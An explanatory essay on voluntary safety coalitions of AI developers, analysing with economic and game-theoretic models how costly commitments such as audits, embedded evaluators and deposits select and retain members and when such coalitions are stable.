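# Costly Commitments and Their Enforcement in Voluntary Coalitions of AI Developers

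## Voluntary coalitions of AI developers and what they ask of members

Since 2023, many of the companies that compete to build large AI models have also joined groups and accords on safety. These are *voluntary coalitions*, which a developer may join, decline to join or leave without breaking the law. Most of them ask for little. Leading developers made eight promises in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* in 2023, but there is no penalty for breaking them and nobody checks whether they are kept. In December 2026, people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped to draw up the Dumfries House Principles, a text on human accountability for AI. The Ditchley Foundation said explicitly in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. A few arrangements since 2025 go much further and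 let outside evaluators or a competitor's staff examine the models themselves.

A coalition can ask a developer for just a signature, or it can ask the developer to open its models to outsiders and rivals. Easy terms give members no reason to leave, but they also let in companies that never meant to do anything. Hard terms will put some companies off, but those that accept them may stay, either because they were serious from the start or because they find over time that they have too much to lose by leaving.

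### Why developers would want a coalition

The case for a voluntary coalition begins with the race between developers. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the leading laboratories have a commercial reason to outpace one another, regardless of what they have said publicly about safety, so their models may advance faster than their safeguards. Felstead draws on Amanda Askell and colleagues, who in 2019 called the race a collective action problem, in which all developers would be better off cooperating but each believes it does better by defecting.

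In an example with invented numbers, two developers can each take care or hurry. If both take care, each gets 3 points. If both hurry, each gets 1. If only one hurries, it gets 4 because it reaches the market first, and the careful one gets 0. Both would rather have 3 than 1, but each gets one point more by hurrying, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both hurry and get 1.

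Real developers may not face these numbers. Felstead grants that safe products may bring some profit, where customers want them or where a company fears costly regulation. If a developer that hurried while the other took care got only 2, each would take care as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and exchanging believable promises might be enough. Much of the disagreement over easily made promises is about which of these two situations AI developers are in.

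Felstead also lists several gains that have little to do with slowing anyone down: a rival's tests may find failures that a developer's own tests miss, news of an accident at one laboratory can help another avoid repeating it, and pooled computing power helps small laboratories do safety work they could not otherwise afford. Felstead supports this with what European and American competition authorities have written about joint research in general, but has no measurements from AI laboratories, so these gains are only reasonable expectations.

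In September 2026 the head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). His complaint was about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. A company may well join a coalition, and stay in it, to influence those rules, whether or not it is careful with its models.

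### The basic terms

A *free-rider* benefits from a group effort without contributing its share. Among AI developers, it would be a company that enjoys the public trust its rivals have earned through careful testing but saves itself the expense of testing. That trust benefits the whole industry, including companies outside the coalition. A *club good* is a benefit that members share and can keep from outsiders, such as warnings about a new way around a model's safeguards that members pass only to one another. A coalition can threaten to cut a member off from these warnings, but not from the public's trust in the industry.

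A *cheap pledge* is a promise that takes almost no sacrifice to make and little to break, like most New Year's resolutions. A *costly commitment* takes some sacrifice to make, keep or break, and it matters which. A commitment to an evening course with a non-refundable fee is costly to make. A promise to drive a neighbour's child to school every morning is costly to keep, and a phone contract with an exit charge is costly to break.

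In November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, backed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Its premise is that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. A company that did all of this would lose time and business. But BetaKit also reported that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the promises, so a company that does not intend to keep them gives up almost nothing by signing.

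A *commitment device* is an arrangement by which someone penalizes or prevents their own later defection. The usual example is giving a friend your car keys before a party. Many such devices work through a *forfeit*, which is whatever a member loses if it leaves or is caught breaking its commitment, such as a deposit, access to something, or its reputation.

Strict membership terms can affect both who joins a coalition and whether members stay. Suppose an amateur choir takes a deposit from each singer in September and returns it after the last concert in June, and singers who quit early forfeit it. Half-hearted singers never join. This is a *selection effect*, in which the requirement changes who becomes a member because those who meant to defect stay out. A singer who did join but is tired of it by February stays on to get the money back. This is a *holding effect*, in which the requirement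 makes a given member more likely to stay and comply. A low dropout rate alone doesn't show how much each effect contributes. The difference matters for AI because if strict terms work only by selection, the most worrying developers will stay outside the coalition. If the terms also hold members, it makes sense to bring in developers whose commitment is doubtful.

In the invented example, hurrying alone brings a developer 4 and taking care brings 3. If any developer that hurries loses a deposit of 2, the reward for hurrying alone falls to 2, which is less than the reward for care. If the coalition catches only half of those who hurry, the expected loss is 1, and hurrying alone brings the same 3 as care. The coalition therefore has to consider the size of the forfeit and the chance of detection together.

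A *self-enforcing coalition* needs no deposit, court or other outside authority to keep its membership stable, because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A car pool is self-enforcing if every rider saves money by staying and nobody else lives near enough to save by joining.

Two of the more demanding obligations are joint testing and hosting embedded evaluators. In *joint testing*, or joint red-teaming, developers examine one another's models for dangerous abilities or failures. An *embedded evaluator* is an independent assessor with continuing access to a developer's internal systems, close to that of an employee.

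### Staying, complying and making AI safer

People often call a coalition successful without saying whether they mean *retention* (the share of members that remain over a stated period), *compliance* (members doing what they promised), or safer AI as a result. A coalition can retain members that don't comply, and compliance may not make AI safer.

Retention is the easiest of the three to measure, since it takes only membership lists from two dates. It is also the easiest to achieve, since members have no reason to leave a coalition that asks nothing of them. In some cases, retention hardly applies. The Ditchley Foundation named companies whose people contributed to the Dumfries House Principles but did not mention signatures, so it is unclear what leaving would involve.

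Verifying compliance requires someone to check, and a promise definite enough for them to tell whether the developer kept it. Nearly any developer could claim to honour "prudence at the frontier", one of the themes at Dumfries House. But if a developer promises to publish safety test results with each major release, an outsider can quickly check whether it has done so.

For a commitment to improve safety, the promised measure also has to work, and members have to do more of it than they would have done anyway. When OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's released models in August 2025, both also said that their newer models were better, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, but those models might have been better even without the exercise.

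Retention, compliance and improvements in safety can also conflict. For example, one coalition of ten developers might ask members to sign a set of principles, while another of the same size asks them to accept embedded evaluators. After three years, the first might still have all ten members, with only two acting on the principles. The second might have lost four members, with the remaining six all complying. The first has the higher retention rate, at 100 per cent against 60, but the second has three times as many developers complying. Which coalition has made AI safer depends on the four that left. If they were minor companies, the second has probably done more good. If they build the most capable models and are now hurrying to profit from the other six's caution, it may have done less.

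### What coalitions ask for

Voluntary coalitions ask AI developers for commitments that range from signing a statement to entering a contract that a court could enforce. Each requires a developer to spend money, accept delays, disclose secrets and give up some freedom to change course.

| Obligation | Money | Delay | Secrecy | Freedom | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principle | Some staff time | None | None | Almost none lost | Dumfries House Principles, 2026 |
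| Published policy | Staff to write it and run the tests in it | Small, before each release | The public reads what the developer chooses to print | Critics can quote it back | Model reports promised to the White House, 2023 |
| Incident sharing | A small team | Small | Rivals learn of failures | Little lost | Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 |
| Audit chosen by the company | The auditor's fee | Moderate, if a release waits for the audit | The auditor sees what the developer shows it | The developer can change auditors | Accenture at Anthropic, 2026 |
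| Embedded evaluator | Office space, equipment, staff time | Moderate, more if findings hold up a release | An outsider sees internal work | The developer gives up its veto over findings | METR at Anthropic, 2026 |
| Joint testing | Staff and computing on both sides | Moderate, more if it precedes release | A rival studies the model's weaknesses | The rival picks the tests and may publish | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 |
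| Enforceable contract | Lawyers, and damages after a breach | Whatever the terms require | Whatever the terms require | Leaving early has a legal price | OpenAI–Anthropic testing deal, under negotiation in 2026 |

The ranking follows the usual form of each obligation, and particular cases depart from it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced its information-sharing agreement in March of that year, but Felstead notes that very few details of how it works are public. Members may be giving up a good deal of secrecy or hardly any. The contract between OpenAI and Anthropic would have been less demanding than its place in the last row suggests. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, each company would have reached the other's commercial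 models through the interface that software developers use, and kept none of the data. That is far less access than an embedded evaluator has. The contract would have added legal force, but a source cited in SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a Korean news report, could not say whether the two companies ever concluded it.

The line between a company-chosen audit and an embedded evaluator is also blurry. Anthropic calls the consulting firm Accenture an embedded evaluator, but it pays Accenture for the work and already runs a joint business group with the firm, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These ties make the arrangement closer to an ordinary audit. The outside auditors that several laboratories promised in an accord at the White House in 2026 could be either kind.

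Money is probably the least burdensome of the four demands for companies of this size. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to put at least $1 billion into AI safety over five years. Developers and outside evaluators have found publication harder to agree on. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could print because they feared leaking trade secrets, according to the Reuters reporting in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The facts a company most wants to keep to itself can be the ones an evaluator needs to judge the risk. Even METR, the non-profit whose staff work inside Anthropic, has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

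Rivals that cooperate also run a legal risk. Felstead reports that people inside the laboratories worry that working together will draw the attention of antitrust authorities, and thinks this worry may deter them even where it has no good legal basis. SBS reported that paying subscribers brought an antitrust class action in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of development and the heads of competing companies agreed.

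Most of the evidence on whether such costs keep members comes from outside AI. Theoretical models can show how a requirement would affect self-interested members, given assumed payoffs. In laboratory experiments, researchers can impose the requirement at random, which is the cleanest way to tell whether it keeps members or attracts people who would have stayed anyway, but the stakes are small. Statistics on communes and industry programmes cover real stakes over many years, but those groups chose their own rules, so a strict group may have lasted because of the people it attracted. Case histories trace how particular groups held together or failed, but there are few of them. The record of AI developers covers the right companies, but almost all of their demanding arrangements date from 2025 and 2026, which is too recent for retention to mean much. Law and contract determine whether anyone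 could collect a forfeit.

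## Theory: how a costly requirement selects and holds members

Much of the theory about demanding membership terms comes from the economics of religion. Strict sects forbid ordinary food, clothing or pastimes, yet many of them thrive. The economist Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, explained this by treating religion as a club good, from which each member gets more when the others put more in. A hymn, for example, sounds better when the whole congregation sings. Under that assumption, rational members with ordinary motives can be better off in a group with strange and apparently pointless rules. Iannaccone also applied the model to fraternities, communes, political parties and work groups. Oxford University Press (2013) adds prison gangs, which often require tattoos, and notes that all these groups require something visible that reduces a member's opportunities elsewhere.

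The rules are a response to free-riding. In *Religious Clubs*, Carvalho (2018) gives the example of the 1967 Summer of Love, when students in San Francisco offered free food, clothing and medical care to anyone who came. The students returned the next year, but so did people who wanted only the free food and lodging, and the movement collapsed.

Carvalho notes that religious groups often can't solve this problem by charging a fee or punishing members who contribute too little, because they can't monitor members' efforts and because money incentives are taboo. A dress code is easier to enforce. McBride (2014) points out in *Why Churches Need Free-riders* that a church can see whether people follow such rules and can make access depend on it. Economists call this a second-best solution. In a group that can't observe effort directly, a dress code may prevent more waste than it causes, though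 it would be pure waste if the group could.

Carvalho distinguishes two ways in which costly rules help a group. *Screening* keeps likely free-riders from joining, which is the selection effect. *Substitution* leads members to put more into the group because the rules reduce what they can get elsewhere. Substitution is one source of the holding effect, though it affects members' compliance more directly than their decision to stay.

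### Screening

Suppose that membership of a coalition is worth 5 to every developer, and that members must undergo an audit. The audit costs a developer 2 if it already does the safety work, because it only has to show its records, and 8 if it would have to do the work first. A developer that already does the work therefore gains 3 by joining, while one that doesn't would lose 3 and so stays out. The coalition doesn't need to know in advance which developers do the work.

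The audit separates the two developers only because the value of membership, 5, lies between their costs. If membership is worth 1.5, neither developer joins. If it is worth 9, both join, and an outsider learns nothing about a developer's care from its membership. A coalition that makes membership more attractive, for instance by securing government contracts for its members, may therefore have to make its audit harder. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, describe a related problem in which rewards create doubt about why someone has done a good deed.

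The audit also has to cost the careless developer more than the careful one, because a fee that is the same for everyone can't separate them. If membership is worth 5 to each, both would join at a fee of 4 and neither would at a fee of 6.

So far the value of membership has been fixed, but a coalition's reputation is worth less once careless developers share it. Suppose membership is worth 9 at first, and each careless member lowers its value by 0.4 for everyone. Joining costs a careless developer 8. The first to join gets 8.6, and the second gets 8.2. A third would get only 7.8, so it stays out, and the coalition ends up with two careless members.

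Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013), in *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*, call such members "infiltrators" and work out when they appear. In their model, people divide their money between themselves and a group, and a strict group reduces the return on whatever its members keep. Free-riders all stay out only if

s(strict) − s(easy) > r × (G − 1) × g

Here s is the share of the private return that a group takes away, r is what each member receives for every unit given, G is the number of members, and g is the share of their money that the other members give. In a group of four with r at 0.4, if the others give half their money, the right-hand side is 0.4 × 3 × 0.5, or 0.6, so the strict group must take away over 60 percentage points more of the private return than the easy-going group does. If the others give only a fifth, the threshold is 24 points. Generous members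 attract infiltrators, so a group whose members give more needs harsher terms to keep infiltrators out.

When screening is perfect in this model, members have less money than the free-riders they have kept out. They join anyway because, as Aimone and colleagues assume, some people get satisfaction from giving. The audit example depends on a similar assumption, since one of the two developers was already doing the safety work before the coalition existed. Screening can only identify developers who are already careful.

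### Substitution

To illustrate substitution, suppose four members each have 10 units of effort. A unit that a member keeps for its own projects returns 1 to that member. A unit given to the common effort returns 0.5 to each of the four, or 2 in total. Each member gets more from keeping a unit (1) than from giving it (0.5), so all four keep everything and get 10 each. If they all gave everything, each would get 20, half of the 40 units given.

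Now the group adopts a requirement that cuts the return on a kept unit to 0.4. Giving a unit returns 0.5 to the giver, so all four members give everything and each gets 20. The requirement produces nothing itself, but it doubles everyone's return by making it less rewarding to keep units. Members lose nothing to the requirement because nobody keeps any units.

A weaker requirement would do harm. If it cut the private return only to 0.6, members would still do better by keeping than by giving, and each would get 6 instead of the original 10. The requirement works only if it pushes the private return below what a member gets back from its own contribution, here 0.5. Makowsky (2010), in *A Theory of Liberal Churches*, finds the same all-or-nothing pattern in Iannaccone's original model, where identical members do best with either no sacrifice or total sacrifice. In Aimone and colleagues' laboratory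 test of the model, the private return never fell below the threshold, so participants always earned more by keeping than by giving.

The requirement must also apply to every unit of outside activity. Carvalho (2015), in *Sacrifice and Sorting in Clubs*, compares it to a per-unit tax. A flat joining fee of 3 would leave each member 3 poorer but would not change the choice between 1 and 0.5. Econlib's *Religious Fundamentalism and the Art of Motorcycle Club Maintenance* gives a secular example. Leading academics often look down on colleagues who do outside consulting, so a professor who spends time on it earns money but loses some standing.

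For AI developers, the equivalent would be a rule that makes rushing less profitable. If members had to wait for a rival's tests before each release, they would gain less by finishing a model early. An annual membership fee would not reduce that gain.

Whether substitution also keeps members in the group depends on whether those who leave still receive the group's benefit. In the example, a member that leaves escapes the requirement, keeps its 10 units at the full return of 1, and gets 10. It would get 20 inside, so it stays. This assumes that the group can shut leavers out. If the benefit reaches outsiders, as public trust in the industry does, the leaver also collects 0.5 on each of the 30 units that the other three members give. Its total is then 25, so it does better by leaving.

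### Signals and commitment devices

Iannaccone's groups impose costs on their members, but a developer can also take on a cost voluntarily. Commitment devices rest on the economist Thomas Schelling's argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up one's own options can be an advantage in bargaining, because a threat or promise is easier to believe from someone who can't back out of it.

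Michael Spence, another economist, studied the different problem of how to prove a quality that others can't see. In his 1973 model of the job market, a degree is worth something to employers even if students learn nothing useful from it, as long as studying is easier for more able people. The audit example meets the same condition, since the careful developer pays 2 and the careless one 8. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, notes that Spence later distinguished such signals from "contingent contracts", whose terms take effect once the buyer can observe quality directly. A warranty is an example.

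Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, made a similar distinction for states. A government *sinks costs* when it pays in advance, for instance by mobilizing troops. It *ties its hands* when it commits publicly, so that voters will punish it for backing down. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. A leader who ties their hands loses nothing by keeping their word, while the money spent on mobilization is gone either way. Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't seem to hold in every real case. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applied the distinction to institutions that states join, which may influence their members by committing them or may only serve as a costly signal.

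Quek extends Fearon's two types of costly signal to four by asking when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on the sender keeping its word. In his example of an American nuclear base in an allied country, the price of building the base is a sunk cost. The price of running it is an *installment cost*, which falls due later whether or not anyone attacks the ally. The sender bears a *reducible cost* at the start but can offset it by following through. Quek compares this to packing one's bags before threatening to move out, because someone who does leave would have had to pack anyway. A deposit that a coalition returns to members who keep their promises is also a reducible cost.

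Quek tested the four kinds of signaling cost on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Each read about a country that had threatened war over territory and sent a signal costing 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then judged how likely the country was to carry out the threat. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made the threat more believable only when the cost was 10, while reducible costs did so at 2. If the result carries over to AI coalitions, a modest refundable deposit would convince outsiders more than a modest fee. But Quek's participants were onlookers judging an imaginary dispute, so the experiment can't show whether senders keep their promises.

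Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner apply the same four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The table gives one of their examples for each kind of cost, and the last column adds what that cost means for a member deciding whether to leave a coalition.

| Kind of cost | When the member pays | If it keeps its word | AI example from CSET | Reason to stay |
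|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the start | No refund | Large investments in testing facilities | None |
| Installment | Later, once or repeatedly | Still has to pay | Sustained verification of AI systems | None, and any payment it could escape is a reason to leave |
| Tied hands | Later, after breaking its word | Pays nothing | Public commitments to test models | The penalty, if leaving counts as a breach |
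| Reducible | At the start | Offsets some or all of the cost | Investments in models whose workings are easier to interpret | Whatever it has yet to recover |

CSET defines costly signals in general as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands well but not sunk costs, because a developer that has built a testing facility has spent the money whether or not it backs down.

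### What makes a member stay

A member that is thinking of leaving compares two futures. Let B be the benefits it would get from now on by staying, and C the costs of staying, such as further audits. Let O be what it could gain outside over the same period, and F the forfeit it would lose by leaving. Finally, let S be what it has already spent on membership. Staying is worth B − C − S, and leaving is worth O − F − S. Since S appears in both, it cancels out, and the member stays if

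B + F ≥ C + O

Suppose that membership brings a developer 5 a year, the yearly audit costs it 2, and it could make 4 a year outside the coalition by hurrying. Over the coming year, staying is worth 3 and leaving is worth 4, so without a forfeit the developer leaves. A forfeit of 1 is just enough to keep it for that year. The amount it paid to join, whether 2 or 200, doesn't affect this calculation.

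The entrance cost does affect the decision to join, because the developer can still avoid paying S. It can therefore select members, but once sunk it can't hold them. A yearly audit fee affects the decision to join and each decision to renew, so it keeps selecting and pushes out members whose circumstances have changed. A refundable deposit, like the one the choir took from its singers, both selects members and holds them.

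Selection depends on a developer's situation when it joins, and that situation can change later. If a breakthrough raises the profit of hurrying from 4 to 7, the same careful developer will leave unless the forfeit is at least 4. A coalition that has screened its members well might therefore still need a way to keep them from leaving.

Quek sees a similar weakness in installment costs. A sender that promises to bear future costs may later stop bearing them, and if that risk is serious, the sender needs a tied-hands mechanism to make the promise believable. For example, a developer that promises to host an embedded evaluator for five years will bear most of the cost after making the promise, and without a penalty it can avoid that cost by ending the arrangement.

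The claim that past costs don't hold anyone needs two qualifications. First, some past spending makes future compliance cheaper. A developer that has built a testing facility will find next year's audit easier, so C is lower. Second, some requirements leave a lasting mark on the member. A gang member with a tattooed face has poor prospects of getting an ordinary job even after leaving, so O is lower. These lasting effects hold the member, which simply burning money would not do.

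A member can also stay and break its promises quietly, in which case the chance of detection matters as well as the forfeit.

### How an audit differs from a sacrifice

A member who shaves their head for a sect shows that they were willing to do it. An audit also burdens the member, but the auditor may find a fault that the developer had missed, or discover that the developer hasn't done what it promised. So an audit can be useful even when it screens out nobody. For example, when membership is worth 9 and both developers join, the auditor may still catch the careless one.

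An audit combines three kinds of signal from the signalling literature. The preparation is a sunk cost, later visits are installments, and the risk of exposure ties the developer's hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, analysed a comparable mixture. Mobilizing troops costs money whatever happens, but it also raises the chance of winning a war. Bluffing is possible in his model, which includes both effects, but not in models with only one. His result concerns wars, but it is a reason not to assume that a developer is careful because it has accepted an expensive audit. The developer may have wanted the auditor's advice or the publicity.

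The sacrifice model also supports expensive audits less than it appears to. Aimone and colleagues consider sacrifice particularly useful where monitoring is too difficult for punishment, exclusion or fees to work. A good audit is a form of monitoring, so a coalition that has one can punish or expel members for what they do and has less need for a requirement that is merely burdensome. If two audits would find the same faults and deter the same careless developers, the coalition should choose the cheaper one.

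The audit's thoroughness also affects screening. If auditors only read the documents a developer hands them, the careless developer might pass at a cost of 3 instead of 8, and it would join because membership is worth 5. If auditors demand so much access that trade secrets are at risk, the cost might rise to 6 for the careful developer and 12 for the careless one, and neither would join. CSET similarly warns that transparency for the sake of signalling can conflict with privacy and security.

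### Objections and replies

One objection is that hard requirements drive away valuable members. In Makowsky's computer model, people with different wages choose among groups that demand different amounts of sacrifice. Higher demands lead members to contribute more, but they put off people with high wages, who have more money to give and lose more when a rule restricts what they do outside the group. The all-or-nothing result disappears when wages differ, and moderate groups can do best. Moderate groups are also common in practice. From a 2005 survey of Americans, Makowsky estimated that respondents devoted an average of 3.56 per cent of their "full income", the most they could earn, to their congregations.

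The objection is serious for AI developers. A rule that delays releases hurts the company with the best model to release most, so a coalition could lose the developer whose caution matters most, even if that developer is conscientious. A large forfeit can also keep conscientious developers out. Suppose a careful developer sees a one-in-four chance that it will have to leave for some unrelated reason, such as a merger. A deposit of 16 then costs it 4 on average. The audit costs another 2, bringing the total to 6. Membership is worth only 5, so the developer stays out. Makowsky replies that groups with different demands can exist side by side, each attracting different members. But several AI coalitions of varying strictness would also give a careless developer a lenient one to join.

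Costly rules may also select members for traits that have nothing to do with contributing. In Carvalho's 2015 model, people prefer the company of others like themselves. A small minority group has less trouble with free-riding, and this attracts outsiders from the majority. A membership cost keeps them away because they value the group's company less than the minority does. The smaller the minority, the higher the cost has to be. Carvalho regards this effect as an addition to screening, but it makes the survival of strict groups harder to interpret, since their members may have stayed because they were alike. Aimone and colleagues raise a similar doubt. Some people may just like sacrifice, and data from real groups can't rule this out without detailed information about members' motives. An AI coalition that required members to endorse a particular view of AI risk might likewise attract developers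 that think alike, whether or not they test their models carefully.

McBride objects that churches need some free-riders. People become more willing to contribute as they get used to a religion, so a church that admits only contributors will eventually run out of them. He notes that nearly 8 million Jehovah's Witnesses preach from door to door each month, and that a similar number of people attend meetings without actively contributing. In his account, strictness is still useful because it discourages the people least likely ever to contribute. By the same reasoning, an AI coalition could admit a developer with weak testing and let it learn from the others for a year or two. The coalition would need to set a deadline for contributing, or the newcomer could keep learning from its rivals' work without ever contributing.

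The original model also does not easily explain why established groups so often relax their demands. Carvalho describes an extension he developed with Mark Koyama, in which members can give either time or money. A group does best to restrict outside work when wages are low, so that members give more time, and to relax the rules when wages are high, so that members can earn and donate. Carvalho and Koyama use this to explain why, when Jewish communities in nineteenth-century Europe gained access to the wider economy, a liberal Reform movement developed in Germany while ultra-Orthodox Judaism, stricter than traditional practice, emerged in Eastern Europe. Relaxing the rules can therefore be a sensible response to prosperity, but for a safety coalition, money is a poor substitute for access. If rich developers could pay into a research fund instead of admitting evaluators, more of them might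 stay, but nobody would be checking their models.

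## Theory: how much a coalition can demand before members leave

A developer's benefit from a safety coalition depends on what the other members do, and they may change course when one of them leaves. If they abandon their commitments, the leaver loses whatever the coalition was achieving, but if they keep them, it still gets the results without contributing. Economists know this problem from environmental treaties, because no court or police force can make a country join a treaty or stay in one.

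### Stable coalitions

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied when environmental treaties are self-enforcing, meaning that no country gains by leaving or joining, given how the others would react.

Suppose six developers are considering a safety measure that costs each adopter 7. Each adoption makes the whole industry more trustworthy, which is worth 3 to each of the six. A developer that adopted the measure alone would lose 4, so none does. If all six adopted it, each would get 18 in benefits at a cost of 7, for a net gain of 11. Now suppose some of them form a coalition whose members adopt the measure together, but only if that leaves them better off than doing nothing.

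| Members | Gain to each member if the coalition acts | Gain to each outsider | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 6 | The members don't act, so everyone gets 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | Stable |
| 4 | 5 | 12 | A member that leaves gets 9, so one leaves |
| 5 | 8 | 15 | A member that leaves gets 12, so one leaves |
| 6 | 11 | No outsiders | A member that leaves gets 15, so one leaves |

The stable coalition has three members. If one leaves, it is no longer worthwhile for the other two to act, so the leaver gets 0 instead of 2. An outsider gets 9 and would get only 5 by joining. The three members and three outsiders together gain 33, half of the 66 they would gain if all six joined.

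If the measure costs 16 instead of 7, five members acting together would each lose 1, so a coalition acts only if all six belong. Each then gains 2. All six stay because if anyone left, the other five would not act and everyone would get 0. Full membership is stable because the measure is barely worth doing, which also means the six members' combined gain is only 12.

The stable size in this example is the smallest number of members who gain by acting together, regardless of how many developers there are. With 60 developers and a cost of 7, the coalition would still have three members, and 57 would free-ride. Barrett (1994) reached a similar conclusion with two richer models, in which treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource. Barrett observed in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve the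 most. Large gains call for stiff penalties against free-riders, which usually hurt the countries that impose them too.

### Patience and short races

In the stable coalition of three, the other two members stopped acting as soon as one left. In practice they would need time to react. Suppose they take one period, during which the leaver gains 6 from their efforts and another 3 by getting ahead of them commercially. After that, nobody acts and the leaver gets nothing. Leaving therefore earns it a total of 9, while staying earns it 2 every period.

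Let d be the value a developer puts on a gain in the next period, compared with the same gain now. Staying is worth 2 + 2d + 2d² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − d). The developer stays if

2/(1 − d) ≥ 9, or d ≥ 7/9

With periods of a year, 7/9 corresponds to an interest rate of about 29 per cent, so only a very impatient developer would leave if the race were certain to continue. But d also depends on how likely it is that there will be a next period. If there is a one-in-four chance that the race ends first, even a perfectly patient developer has a d of only 0.75, and it leaves. A short race makes 7/9 harder to reach, though the threshold itself stays the same. If everyone knows when the race will end, the agreement can unravel completely. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last period, so nobody loses anything by leaving in the period before it, and so on back to the start.

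The race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. If members of the invented coalition faced those odds, d could be no higher than 0.8. A developer that valued the next round's gains even 3 per cent less than this round's would leave.

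Slow reactions also raise the threshold. If the others take two periods to respond, the leaver collects 9 twice, and the condition becomes d² ≥ 7/9, so d must be at least 0.88. With three periods, d must be at least 0.92. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar case for quick verification of agreements between states, because if one side can abandon an agreement as soon as it detects a breach, the other has no time to build a large lead.

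Members need less patience to stay if they lose a deposit by leaving. With a deposit of 4, a member that leaves gains 5 instead of 9, so a patience of d = 0.6 is enough to keep it in the coalition.

All these figures assume that cooperation never resumes. But once the leaver has collected its 9, all three developers would gain 2 a period by starting again, and if they do so immediately, the leaver loses nothing by leaving. Barrett raises this problem against the "folk theorems" of game theory, which show that sufficiently patient players who keep meeting can sustain any feasible outcome, but which don't allow for renegotiation. When three or more players can renegotiate, full cooperation may be impossible. In the example, even perfectly patient developers would have to suspend cooperation for four periods to make leaving unprofitable, and the other two members would each lose 8 by punishing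 the one that left.

### Deep demands and wide membership

A coalition that asks for more gives its members more reason to defect. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, used this point against what they called the "managerial school" of treaty scholars, who had found that countries mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. These scholars blamed the exceptions on vague wording, lack of capacity and events outside governments' control, and recommended help and consultation rather than punishment.

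Downs and colleagues replied that a high rate of compliance may just mean that the treaties are easy to keep, since countries choose which ones to sign. They compared this to a school board member who finds that her district's orchestras still make few mistakes after losing 75 per cent of their rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She hasn't noticed that the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

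"Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" defines a treaty's *depth* as how far it requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it. In the paper's model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other retaliates by raising its tariffs again. Retaliation has to last two periods to deter cheating on a cut of 5 per cent. Even permanent retaliation can't deter cheating on a cut of more than 37.19 per cent, though the countries are fairly patient and value a gain in the next period at 95 per cent of the same gain now.

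Downs and colleagues found this pattern in several real agreements. In the 1990s, world trade rules became stricter as retaliation against violators became easier. From 1954 to 1978, oil tankers discharged between three and thirty times as much oil as an international agreement allowed. New rules then required separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. But a missing tank is much easier to spot than oil discharged at sea, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty and how much from better detection.

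By the same argument, perfect compliance among AI developers would prove little if they had promised only to publish policies they were going to publish anyway. But Barrett thinks a "broad but shallow" agreement can be better than a deep one when spreading the work lowers its total cost. Suppose the easiest 40 per cent of the safety measure costs only 1.5 of the full 7. If all six developers do that much, each gets 7.2 in benefits, for a net gain of 5.7. Their combined gain is 34.2, slightly more than the 33 when three developers do everything. A member that quits while the others carry on gains only 0.3, compared with 4 under the full measure, so a much smaller penalty is enough to keep it in the coalition.

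Other researchers doubt that depth and wide membership conflict as often as this suggests. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traced the conflict to an assumption that all members must adopt identical policies. In his model, members can commit to different levels, and the conflict disappears for many problems. An AI coalition could, for example, ask its largest developers to host embedded evaluators and its smallest only to share news of incidents. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* also shows that a coalition whose members cooperate only partly can start small and grow.

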